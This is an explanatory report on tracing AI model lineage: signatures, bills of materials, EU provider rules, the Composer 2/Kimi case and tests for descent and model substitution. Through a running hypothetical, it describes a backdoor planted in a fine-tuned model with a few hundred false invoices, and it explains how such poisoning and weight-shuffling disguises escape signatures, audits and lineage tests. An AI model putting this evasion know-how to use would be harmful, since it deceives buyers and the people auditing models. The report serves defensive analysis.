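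The simulation counts a model as resolved once it has a definite label, even if that label is wrong, so a harmless model marked restrictive by default counts as a success. This default may be reasonable for licences, because an owner who dislikes it has a reason to supply the correct terms. It would be less useful for a modification record, because marking a model "possibly altered" warns the buyer but doesn't reveal what anyone did to it.

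### From licences to modification records

The audit tracked licence terms, so its half-life does not apply to records of training or damage. A licence is a fixed text that each owner only has to copy, but a modification record needs a new entry at every step, based on facts that only the current owner has. This suggests that training histories are even less complete, and the little evidence available supports this. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of models named a training dataset, about a quarter of the share that named a base model.

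An uploader may drop a licence restriction because it puts off commercial users, but may name a famous parent model because the name attracts downloads. A parent's name could therefore survive longer than its licence terms. Nobody has measured how quickly descriptions of fine-tuning data or known faults disappear from one generation of models to the next.

The audit could also follow only chains that uploaders had disclosed in some form. A model whose maker concealed its origin does not appear as a descendant of another model, so more history has probably been lost than the audit measured. Xu and colleagues note that a restriction may still legally bind a later owner after it has disappeared from the model's page.

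The audit shows that a model's recorded history disappears quickly when each new owner has to volunteer it again. A compulsory model card would prevent some of this loss, but it would not have exposed the backdoor in the Heron example. The accounting firm could have filled in every field honestly and still left out the extra training examples, because only the employee who added them knew about them.

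## Signed files, bills of materials and the EU's rule for modified models

A model card is only as reliable as the person who fills it in. Software developers have a similar problem with programs from public download sites, which they address with digital signatures and machine-readable parts lists. Both tools now exist for AI models. The European Union also requires some companies that modify a model to document their changes, although very few modifications are large enough to trigger this requirement.

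### How model signing works

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns any file, from a one-line note to a 16-gigabyte model, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but the slightest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a given hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file.

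A digital signature ties a file's hash to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. The private key is used to produce a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. If someone alters the file afterwards, its hash no longer matches the signature, and they need the private key to make a new signature that passes the check.

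A model usually comes as a folder of weights, settings and vocabulary files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign the whole folder, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest.

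Publishers can use their own long-term keys, but keys get lost or stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by creating a new key for each signature. The publisher logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the new key to that account and typically expires after ten minutes. The publisher signs the model and no longer needs the private key. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public log whose entries cannot be removed.

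The log lets a publisher notice a signature that somebody else made in its name. It also lets users confirm they received the same version as everyone else. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare it to the public logs of website certificates, which followed the 2011 hack of the certificate company DigiNotar and also expose misuse without preventing it.

Signing a model takes little computing time. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30-gigabyte folder of Llama 3.1 8B in 1.5 seconds. The largest version, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it for hashing. A user who checks a signature has to hash the files again, but the rest of the check takes about six thousandths of a second.

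Few publishers sign their models, however. Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face use its older signing option, according to research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. PyPI, the Python collection, dropped a similar option because few developers used it and many signatures were impossible to verify. Signing is more common on Maven Central, a major collection of Java software, because it refuses unsigned packages. The OpenSSF standard may spread through other sites. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write it, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

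### Why a signature does not record changes

Suppose the laboratory signs Heron, the accounting firm signs its fine-tuned version, and the hosting company signs a 4-bit copy of the firm's model. The hashes below are invented.

| Model | Signer | Size | Start of hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Laboratory | 16 GB | 7c1e90ab |
| Invoice model | Accounting firm | 16 GB | b94f03d2 |
| 4-bit copy | Hosting company | 4 GB | f3a65b18 |

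All three signatures are valid, but the hashes don't show that the models are related. A fine-tune that changes each weight slightly gives a new hash, and so does replacing Heron with a completely different model. Saving the same weights in another file format also gives a new hash, although the model's behaviour stays the same.

A signature therefore proves who published a set of files, but not how they were made. The backdoored invoice model has a valid signature because the firm did publish it. If someone found the backdoor, the signature would still help, since the firm could not easily deny publishing the files. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data and hardware to the signed file, but the signature would only show who made those claims.

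### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a list of parts. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) recounts that manufacturers used such lists long before software companies did. If a flaw turns up in a widely used piece of code, a company can search its software lists for every product that uses that code. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds models and datasets to the list.

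The two main formats for bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The table shows where a model's history goes in each of the three.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX | G7 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | "descendantOf" link | "pedigree" section, under ancestors | Lineage, as part of the model description |
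| Training data | "trainedOn" link to a dataset | Datasets in the model-card section | Separate group of dataset entries |
| Training steps | Free text and settings | "formulation" section, which can list steps | Training properties |

The accounting firm could use any of these to record that its model descends from Heron, with Heron's hash, the name of the invoice dataset and the training settings. A program could then follow the chain without interpreting a model card. The G7 list also separates the producer, which made the model, from the author of the bill of materials, which may be another company, and calls for the author's signature on the document. The list is voluntary and, according to the working group, creates no requirements or standards.

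Whoever writes the bill of materials often lacks the necessary information. In *Unpacking AI's black box*, an article from the software company Red Hat, Grác and Ukrop note that details such as the hardware and the amount of computation may be available only during training. A separate company may hold the details of later fine-tuning. They also point out that the SPDX format has a field for the energy used in training but none for the number of arithmetic operations, the figure the EU's rule for modifiers depends on.

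Adoption was still limited in early 2026, according to *AIBoMGen* (2026), a paper on a tool that creates these records during training. The paper attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping records up to date. It also cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software. Demand may grow because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations to request bills of materials from their suppliers, including for AI software.

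Automatic tools can produce bills of materials quickly but cannot supply missing facts. Erfan and colleagues used OWASP's generator, which rearranges the information on each model's page, to create bills for the Hugging Face models in their study. Every bill had the required fields completed, but these do little more than identify the model and the document. A bill of materials made this way can pass a format check and still omit everything a later user needs to know about training.

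### Signed statements about each step

An attestation is a signed statement about a step from someone who could observe it. Suppose the accounting firm rents a training service. The service hashes the model and the data that the firm supplies, runs the training, hashes the result and signs a statement that links all three hashes. *AIBoMGen* describes such a system. If the next owner's service also records the hash of the model it receives, a reader can follow the chain backwards, even though every step produced a new hash. The statements need not reveal the data, because a hash does not disclose a file's contents.

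The reader still has to trust the service, which works for the firm. Erfan and colleagues list three research systems, Atlas, Laminator and AICert, that rely on security hardware instead. Such hardware generally runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot easily alter, and signs a report of what ran with a key built into the chip. The reader then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

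None of this helps the wholesaler, who only receives answers over the internet. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes that services also sign each answer so that a customer can tell which model version produced it. According to the draft, no commercial service does this yet.

### Proving that a training step took place

A proof of training would let a verifier confirm a declared step without relying on anyone's word. The simplest approach is to repeat the step. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in which the trainer gives the verifier a transcript to show that a particular algorithm, dataset and settings produced the model. The verifier needs to see all the training data, which many companies would refuse to share.

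The cost of repeating a step depends on its size. For common language models, the amount of computation in training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose Heron has 8 billion parameters and the firm fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens. That takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single A100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ a second at half its top speed, so it could repeat the fine-tuning in about nine hours. If the laboratory had trained Heron on 15 trillion tokens, the same chip would need about 150 years to repeat the original training.

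Even an honest repeat of the computation may not give the same hash, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which could let a small hidden change go undetected.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct. It reveals nothing else about the calculation, so the trainer doesn't have to disclose the data. Researchers have built such proofs for simple statistical models and some neural networks, but they are either very large or very slow to produce. Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that no existing system is practical for large models. They propose a more modest scheme in which the trainer publishes a short code that commits it to a dataset, and can later prove whether a particular item was in that dataset. This would help settle a copyright dispute, but it doesn't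 show that the trainer used only the declared data.

A proof of training would reveal whether an employee had secretly trained the model a little more after the declared step, but not the tampering in the Heron example, where the employee put the extra invoices into the dataset itself. That proof would be valid because the declared data did produce the model, and someone would still have to find a few hundred bad examples among the good ones.

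### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the accounting firm counted as a provider, it would be legally required to record some of the information that Hugging Face makes optional.

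The Act does not define when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's (2025) interpretation, published on July 18, 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

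For Heron, the figures are:

- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- threshold: one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- the firm's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The fine-tuning used one 50,000th of the threshold amount. To cross the threshold, the firm would have to train Heron on more than 5 trillion tokens. If the employee's sabotage took 300 invoices of 500 tokens each, it used about one 33-millionth of the threshold amount.

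For modifiers who don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold would still be about 7,000 times the firm's compute.

Other kinds of modification fit the rule poorly. Simple quantisation involves no training, so it uses practically none of the compute that the threshold measures. For merges, the Commission counts the compute used to train all the merged models towards the new model's total. It does not explain whether a hobbyist who merges two models in a few minutes has "used" all that compute for the modification.

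### Why the threshold is so high

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough to justify new documentation. It would probably also involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and could alter systemic risk in ways the original provider could not foresee. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed limit, a company that modified a large model would become a provider after using much less data than one that modified a small model.

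The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. That concern is reasonable, since full provider duties for every hobbyist would probably drive many away or go unenforced.

But the amount of compute is a poor guide to what a modification does. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) warns that the threshold may miss changes that need little compute but substantially alter a model's risks. A fine-tune that disables a model's safeguards is one such change. Below the threshold, it is unclear who has to update the model's documentation. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, reads the guidelines as implying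 that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes made by others. The laboratory may never have heard of the accounting firm, so in practice perhaps nobody would update the documentation.

The guidelines leave some room to treat a small change as significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The FAQ is narrower and describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed one third. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Endal and colleagues suggest that cautious companies document every adaptation, even where the law may not require it.

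One alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied this for the Commission's research centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. Their preferred method scores both models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences to get a distance. If the scores go from 60, 70, 50 and 80 to 62, 69, 50 and 80, the distance is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3. Regulators would have to choose the distance at which a modified model counts as new. This method could catch a modification that used little compute but had broad effects, but it would miss the invoice backdoor, which leaves ordinary scores unchanged. Another of their methods compares answers question by question, but it would reveal the backdoor only if a test question contained the trigger.

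Even a modification above the threshold might leave only a limited record. The new provider has to document only its own modification. If it releases the model free of charge under an open-source licence, and the model does not pose systemic risk, it does not have to keep the technical documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but kept this date, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

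### Vehicle records and model records compared

| | Cars in the United States | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | VIN, which stays the same through repairs | Hash, which changes with every edit |
| Independent reporters | Insurers, salvage yards and state agencies | None required, though a training service can sign attestations |
| Check at transfer | State title office | Voluntary check by the site or the user |
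| Penalty | Federal fine of up to $1,000 per violation | Large EU fines, but only for providers |

A hash prevents cloning better than a VIN does, because nobody can make different weights produce Heron's hash. But it is worse at preserving history, because modifying the weights changes the hash, and nothing connects the new hash to the old one unless someone records the link. A VIN belongs to one car, while thousands of people can hold identical copies of a model and modify them separately, so a model's history has to branch.

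Independent reporters are harder to find for models, which have no equivalent of the car insurer. A training service sees the fine-tuning, but the modifier is its customer, and a hobbyist who merges models on a home computer doesn't need a service. The hardware systems could help here, but only if owners agreed to run them.

OpenSSF recommends verifying signatures when someone uploads a model, puts it to use or builds another model from it. A site like Hugging Face could refuse uploads without a signed record, just as Maven Central refuses unsigned packages. But unlike a car, which needs a title from a state, a model can run without anyone's permission. A publisher who disliked the rule could move to another site, much as title washers looked for states that had not joined the national database.

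The EU's maximum fine is far larger than the American one. But the American reporting duty covers even small salvage yards, while the accounting firm could fine-tune Heron every day without becoming a provider under the EU's rule.

### A record for a model changed three times

The sample record below follows Heron through fine-tuning, merging and quantisation, and assumes all the owners cooperate. "Proved" means anyone with the files can check the entry, if the signing system is sound. "Attested" means someone who observed the step signed a statement about it. "Claimed" means the entry depends on the publisher's word, even if the publisher signed it. The hashes are invented, as before.

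| Step | Entry | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The laboratory published 7c1e… | Proved | Signature and public log |
| Original | Training used 15 trillion tokens | Claimed | Laboratory's model card |
| 1. Fine-tuning | Model 7c1e… and data file 5d20… produced b94f… | Attested | Statement signed by the training service |
| 1. Fine-tuning | The invoices are genuine and correctly labelled | Claimed | Firm's description |
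| 2. Merging | Equal shares of b94f… and e07a… give 61ac… | Proved | Anyone can repeat the merge with the named tool |
| 2. Merging | e07a… is a chat model made from Heron | Claimed | Its uploader's model card |
| 3. Quantisation | 61ac… at 4 bits gives 20d8… | Proved | Anyone can repeat it with the named tool |
| Sale | The paid service runs 20d8… | Claimed | Hosting company's web page |

As long as the intermediate models stay online, the merge and the quantisation can be proved by repeating them, which takes little compute. The evidence for the fine-tuning, which introduced the backdoor, is weaker. The training service truthfully attests that it used data file 5d20…, which contains the employee's false invoices. The one untrue entry, which says the labelling is correct, is only a claim.

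If someone later discovers the backdoor, investigators could use this record to see which data file to examine, and anyone whose model descends from b94f… could learn that it might be affected. The wholesaler could learn this too, if the hosting company was honest about which model it was running.

An owner can also hide a model's history by starting a new record. If the hobbyist uploads the merge as an original model and signs it, the signature will be valid, and the bill of materials can look complete even though it lists no parent models. Someone would have to compare the model's weights or behaviour with Heron's to expose the omission.

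## Composer 2 and Kimi: testing whether one model descends from another

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without mentioning that it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer discovered this from a label that Cursor had left visible by mistake. Since 2024, researchers have developed tests for whether one model descends from another that compare the two models' answers or weights and so don't depend on such a label.

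### How the base model became known

VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours of the launch. Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program that displayed each request, and one request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

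Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed within hours that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and the co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that not mentioning Kimi was a mistake. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported the confirmation on March 23. Moonshot responded that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company, though VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had at first met the licence's attribution terms.

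Cursor's research team then named the base in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team had compared possible bases on coding knowledge, ability to track a changing state, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. The team trained it further on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, updating all the weights. Cursor later disclosed that Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi.

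According to Robinson, only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the base. The EU's guidelines would normally treat a modifier as a provider once its training reaches a third of the original model's computation. Cursor's training would be about nine times that threshold, so Composer 2 may be one of the few modified models that meet it.

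### Why a publisher's nationality is a poor guide

In April 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, wrote to Anysphere about Composer 2, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*. They released their findings on November 20 in a report, which the committee announced in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

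In that report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs warn that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider such derivatives far harder to trace than equipment. Their main examples, Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, show that some large American companies use Chinese models, but not how many do.

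Companies that know which models they are running can plan to replace them. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, writes that DoorDash reported 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could switch most of the others almost at once. Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

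The chairs recommend a standard for recording where models come from and a bill of materials for AI. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they also want to bar China-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. To apply such a ban, an official would have to decide whether Composer 2 is "China-developed". Its publisher is American, and by Robinson's estimate most of its training was too, but it began as a Chinese model. If the official looks only at the publisher, any American company can avoid the ban by relabelling a Chinese model. If any Chinese ancestor counts, the ban also covers models that many later owners have changed.

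In their findings, the chairs accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and copy their abilities. If the accusation is right, those developers' models derive partly from American ones.

A developer's nationality helps identify which government could pressure the developer, but that developer is only one owner in the chain. In the Heron example, the backdoor came from the accounting firm, so knowing the nationality of Heron's original laboratory would not have helped the wholesaler.

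### A test that needs only answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes how someone who can query a model but can't see its weights can test whether it descends from another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only modestly, so a derivative should continue a sentence the same way its parent does more often than an unrelated model would.

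The tester begins with a large set of unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A good prompt has many plausible continuations. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it with "be". The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model and the candidate parent, and records only the first token of each answer. The agreement between the two models is

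agreement = prompts on which both give the same first token / all prompts

This number means little by itself, because unrelated models often agree too. Among the smaller pretrained models in the study, pairs agreed on 33% of prompts on average, and the closest pair, two versions of GPT-2, agreed on 64%. The tester also sends the prompts to control models, which resemble the candidate parent in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect. The suspect must agree with the candidate parent significantly more often than with any control.

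Suppose the wholesaler suspects that its invoice model descends from Heron. On 1,000 prompts the model agrees with Heron 62% of the time and with a control 50% of the time. A z-score expresses this gap as a multiple of the variation expected from chance:

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × 2 / 1,000) = 0.12 / 0.0222 ≈ 5.4

Here 0.56 is the average of the two rates, and 0.44 is 1 minus that average. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in Heron's favour if the true rates were equal, which is about three in 100 million.

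The more controls there are, the greater the risk that at least one comparison will pass by luck. Nikolić and colleagues limit this risk to 5% with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With three controls, the limits are 0.05 / 3, 0.05 / 2 and 0.05. The table adds two more controls to the example.

| Control model | Agreement with suspect | z-score for Heron's lead | p-value | Limit | Result |
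|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 7.6 | less than 10⁻¹³ | 0.017 | Pass |
| B | 50% | 5.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.025 | Pass |
| C | 59% | 1.4 | 0.085 | 0.05 | Fail |

The test doesn't show that Heron is the parent, because Heron's lead over control C could be due to chance. If the rates stayed the same over 3,000 prompts, the last z-score would rise to 2.4 and the p-value would fall to 0.009, so Heron would pass. But control C might be close to the suspect because all three models learned from similar data. In that case, a small real difference between Heron and control C could let Heron pass the larger test even if it isn't the parent.

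### How accurate the test is

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in two collections. One had ten popular models of 1 to 4 billion weights and ten derivatives of each. The other was larger and more varied, with models of under 1 billion weights. The tester had to find a derivative's parent among all the pretrained models in the collection.

With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80% to 90% of derivatives (its recall). As in the Heron example, more prompts were not always better. On the collection of small models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

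The choice of controls mattered more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the first collection and below 10% on the second. The second collection included models for medicine and coding, for which a general model is a poor control. Two unrelated coding models can look like parent and child if every control is bad at coding.

Precision was close to 100% when the tester already suspected a particular parent. But in this experiment Nikolić and colleagues paired each derivative with its true parent and a random wrong one, and telling a parent from a close relative would be harder. The correct answers came partly from uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face and, for many of the smaller models, from names and similar weights, so some apparent errors could be mistakes in the labels.

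The researchers got about the same accuracy from 500 prompts as from 3,000 by choosing prompts on which the known models tend to disagree. The wholesaler could run a 500-prompt test in an afternoon.

Composer 2 would be a harder case than any of these. Kimi K2.5 has 260 times as many weights as the largest models in the study. Cursor also trained it very heavily, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that extensive changes can erase the resemblance. Cursor sends the model a system message, descriptions of its tools and details of recent files along with the user's request. A tester using Cursor therefore can't send only a half-sentence, and would have to add the same extra text to the prompts for Kimi and every control.

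### Comparing the weights

Someone who has both sets of weights can get much stronger evidence. Training starts with random numbers, so corresponding weights in two separately trained models have almost nothing in common. A standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and near 0 for unrelated lists:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, with values scattered evenly around zero, would typically have a similarity about 0.0002 away from zero, so even a result of 0.1 would be hard to explain by chance. If a fine-tuner moves each weight in a random direction by a tenth of the typical weight's size, the similarity to the original is still 0.995.

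Quantisation makes little difference to this test. If the largest weight in a block is three times the typical size, rounding to 4 bits leaves a similarity of about 0.99. An even merge of two unrelated models would have a similarity of about 0.7 to each. In practice the parents of a merge are usually related, so the family is easy to identify but the individual parents may be hard to tell apart. The study of 101 declared parents on Hugging Face had this difficulty with different versions of Qwen.

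A dishonest owner can defeat the simple comparison without retraining the model. The internal units of a neural network have no natural order, so the owner can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match without changing the model's answers. The weights then no longer line up with the original's, and their similarity drops to nearly zero.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) proposes a method called GhostSpec to get around such disguises. It relies on combinations of weights that the owner can't change without changing the model's behaviour. In the part of a language model that relates words to one another, two matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect the result only through their product. If the owner rotates both with the same matrix R, the rotation cancels out:

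(W_Q R)(W_K R)ᵀ = W_Q R Rᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

GhostSpec then computes the singular values of such products, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Shuffling or rotating the inputs doesn't change these values, and ordinary fine-tuning changes them only slightly. In the paper's experiments, the method also still worked when parts of the model were removed or new layers were added. It can't be used on a paid service, so it would help the hosting company in the Heron example but not the wholesaler.

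### Several parents, or a teacher

The test of Nikolić and colleagues can miss the parents of a merged model. When the parent is unknown, the tester picks the closest model and then checks that it agrees with the tested model more often than every other model on the list does, including the other candidates. If the hobbyist's merge agrees equally often with both of its parents, neither passes this check, and the test reports no parent.

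Model Provenance Set, a 2026 method that its developers tried on 455 models, returns a list of parents instead. It tests whether the pool of candidates contains any source of the suspect model. If so, it sets the strongest candidate aside as a probable source and repeats the test on the rest, until the remaining candidates look unrelated. The user chooses how confident they want to be that the list includes every true source, and higher confidence means a longer list. The list can't include a parent that wasn't in the pool.

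Distillation is even harder to detect, because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. The student may answer like its teacher, but so may a model trained on similar text. Nikolić and colleagues count DistilGPT2 among their independent pretrained models, although Hugging Face made it by distilling GPT-2. Their test is designed to detect reused weights, so it would be weak evidence for the House chairs' accusation that Chinese developers copied American models using those models' outputs.

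Someone who knows about the test could also train a model to disagree with its parent on prompts the test is likely to use. Nikolić and colleagues exclude this kind of evasion from their study, so their accuracy figures apply to owners who neglected to declare a parent. The figures probably overstate how often the test would catch an owner who was trying to hide one.

### Fingerprints that owners plant

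A developer can prepare for this kind of test before releasing a model by training it to give secret answers to secret prompts. Suppose the laboratory trains Heron on ten such pairs, including one in which it answers "violet anchor 93" with "lantern". If a stranger's model later gives all ten answers, it almost certainly descends from Heron. The test needs only ten queries and no control models.

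Such a fingerprint is technically a backdoor, although the developer means it to be harmless. It is useful only if it survives whatever later owners do to the model, so developers study how to make hidden behaviour last.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this approach on 11 language models. The planted answers persisted through later fine-tuning on ordinary data and didn't noticeably affect the models' other behaviour. Successive owners can also add their own fingerprints, so the wholesaler's model could in principle carry one from the laboratory and another from the accounting firm, recording part of its history. The wholesaler would need those owners' help to read the fingerprints, since only they know the prompts.

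Nikolić and colleagues note that many schemes for marking models aren't very robust to ordinary modification, and that most come without a guarantee of how reliably an owner can verify the mark. These schemes also require changes to the parent model's training, so they can't help with a model that its developer has already released unmarked.

If a fingerprint survives fine-tuning on unrelated data, so could a backdoor built in the same way, and a buyer should not expect routine retraining to remove it. These experiments are weaker evidence about deliberate removal, because an owner who knows the secret prompt can train the model to answer it differently, which is much more direct than fine-tuning on unrelated data. Fingerprint developers also choose their triggers and training methods for durability, while a saboteur with a few hundred false invoices may have less control over both.

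The table compares the three approaches. Several entries are inferred from how the methods work, because no single study has tried all three on the same models.

| What a later owner does | Agreement between answers | Comparison of weights | Planted fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model | Usually finds the parent | Finds the parent | Often survives |
| Merges it with another | May find one parent or none | Finds the family, but not always the exact parents | May weaken |
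| Quantises it | Should change little | Changes little | Usually survives |
| Distils it into a new model | Suggestive at best | Finds nothing | Usually disappears |
| Disguises it deliberately | Can fail | Simple versions fail, GhostSpec resists some disguises | Fails if the owner finds the secret prompt |

### Is the seller running the model it names?

The wholesaler also worries that the hosting company may advertise one model and run a cheaper one. To check this, a tester runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and compares its answers with those of the paid service. This tests whether the two models are the same, so a close relative of the advertised model counts as a failure.

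Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They sent each service the same prompts repeatedly and compared the spread of its answers with the spread from Meta's published weights. Answers from 11 of the 31 differed significantly, so customers of those services weren't getting exactly the model that Meta had published. This doesn't prove that the 11 companies cheated, because a service might have quantised the model to save money or used different software settings. Customers may not mind such changes if the quality is the same.

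The worst cases seem to involve resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known commercial models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and examined three closely. The resellers' models failed nearly 46% of the identity checks, and on some tasks they performed far worse than the official ones. Three services are too few to estimate how common substitution is, and unofficial resellers are probably less reliable than large hosting companies.

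A careful seller can make substitution hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone often fail when the seller substitutes a quantised version of the same model or switches models for only some requests. For example, suppose the genuine service agrees with the trusted copy on 95% of first tokens and a cheap substitute agrees on 60%. If the seller sends 20% of requests to the substitute, agreement falls to 88%, which a test with 1,000 prompts would easily detect. If the seller sends only 2%, agreement is 94.3%, and the same test would probably miss the switch because the z-score for the difference is 0.7.

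Access to the model's probabilities for each token makes the comparison more sensitive, but many services don't provide them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in security hardware that can sign a report of what it ran. The seller would have to cooperate, as with signed model files and bills of materials.

### A known parent, an unknown history

Lineage tests are most useful when someone has found a fault in a widely used model. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a large organisation that learns of a fault in a base model and needs to find the products built on it. It can query the base model once, save the answers and compare them with those of every model it runs. Any product whose model matches needs checking, though a later owner may already have fixed the fault.

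The same match shows very little about what happened after the model left its first developer. Suppose the accounting firm had made two versions of its invoice model, one with the employee's false invoices and one without. Both would agree closely with Heron and have nearly the same weights. A test for descent would correctly identify Heron as the parent of each, but it would not detect the backdoor in the version trained with the false invoices.

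Subtracting the parent's weights from the derivative's would isolate what changed, but for Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 the result would be about a trillion small numbers rather than a list of training examples or new behaviours. Cursor could describe its training because its staff had carried it out. An outsider with only the two models would have to search for hidden behaviour directly and need some idea of what to look for.

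## Second-hand disk drives: what owners thought they had erased

Data often stays on a disk drive after someone tries to erase it, a problem known as data remanence. Sellers of used drives have long assumed that their old files were gone, much as someone who retrains a model to remove an unwanted behaviour may assume that the behaviour is gone. Researchers can measure how common data remanence is by buying used drives and reading them.

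### Why deleted files stay on the disk

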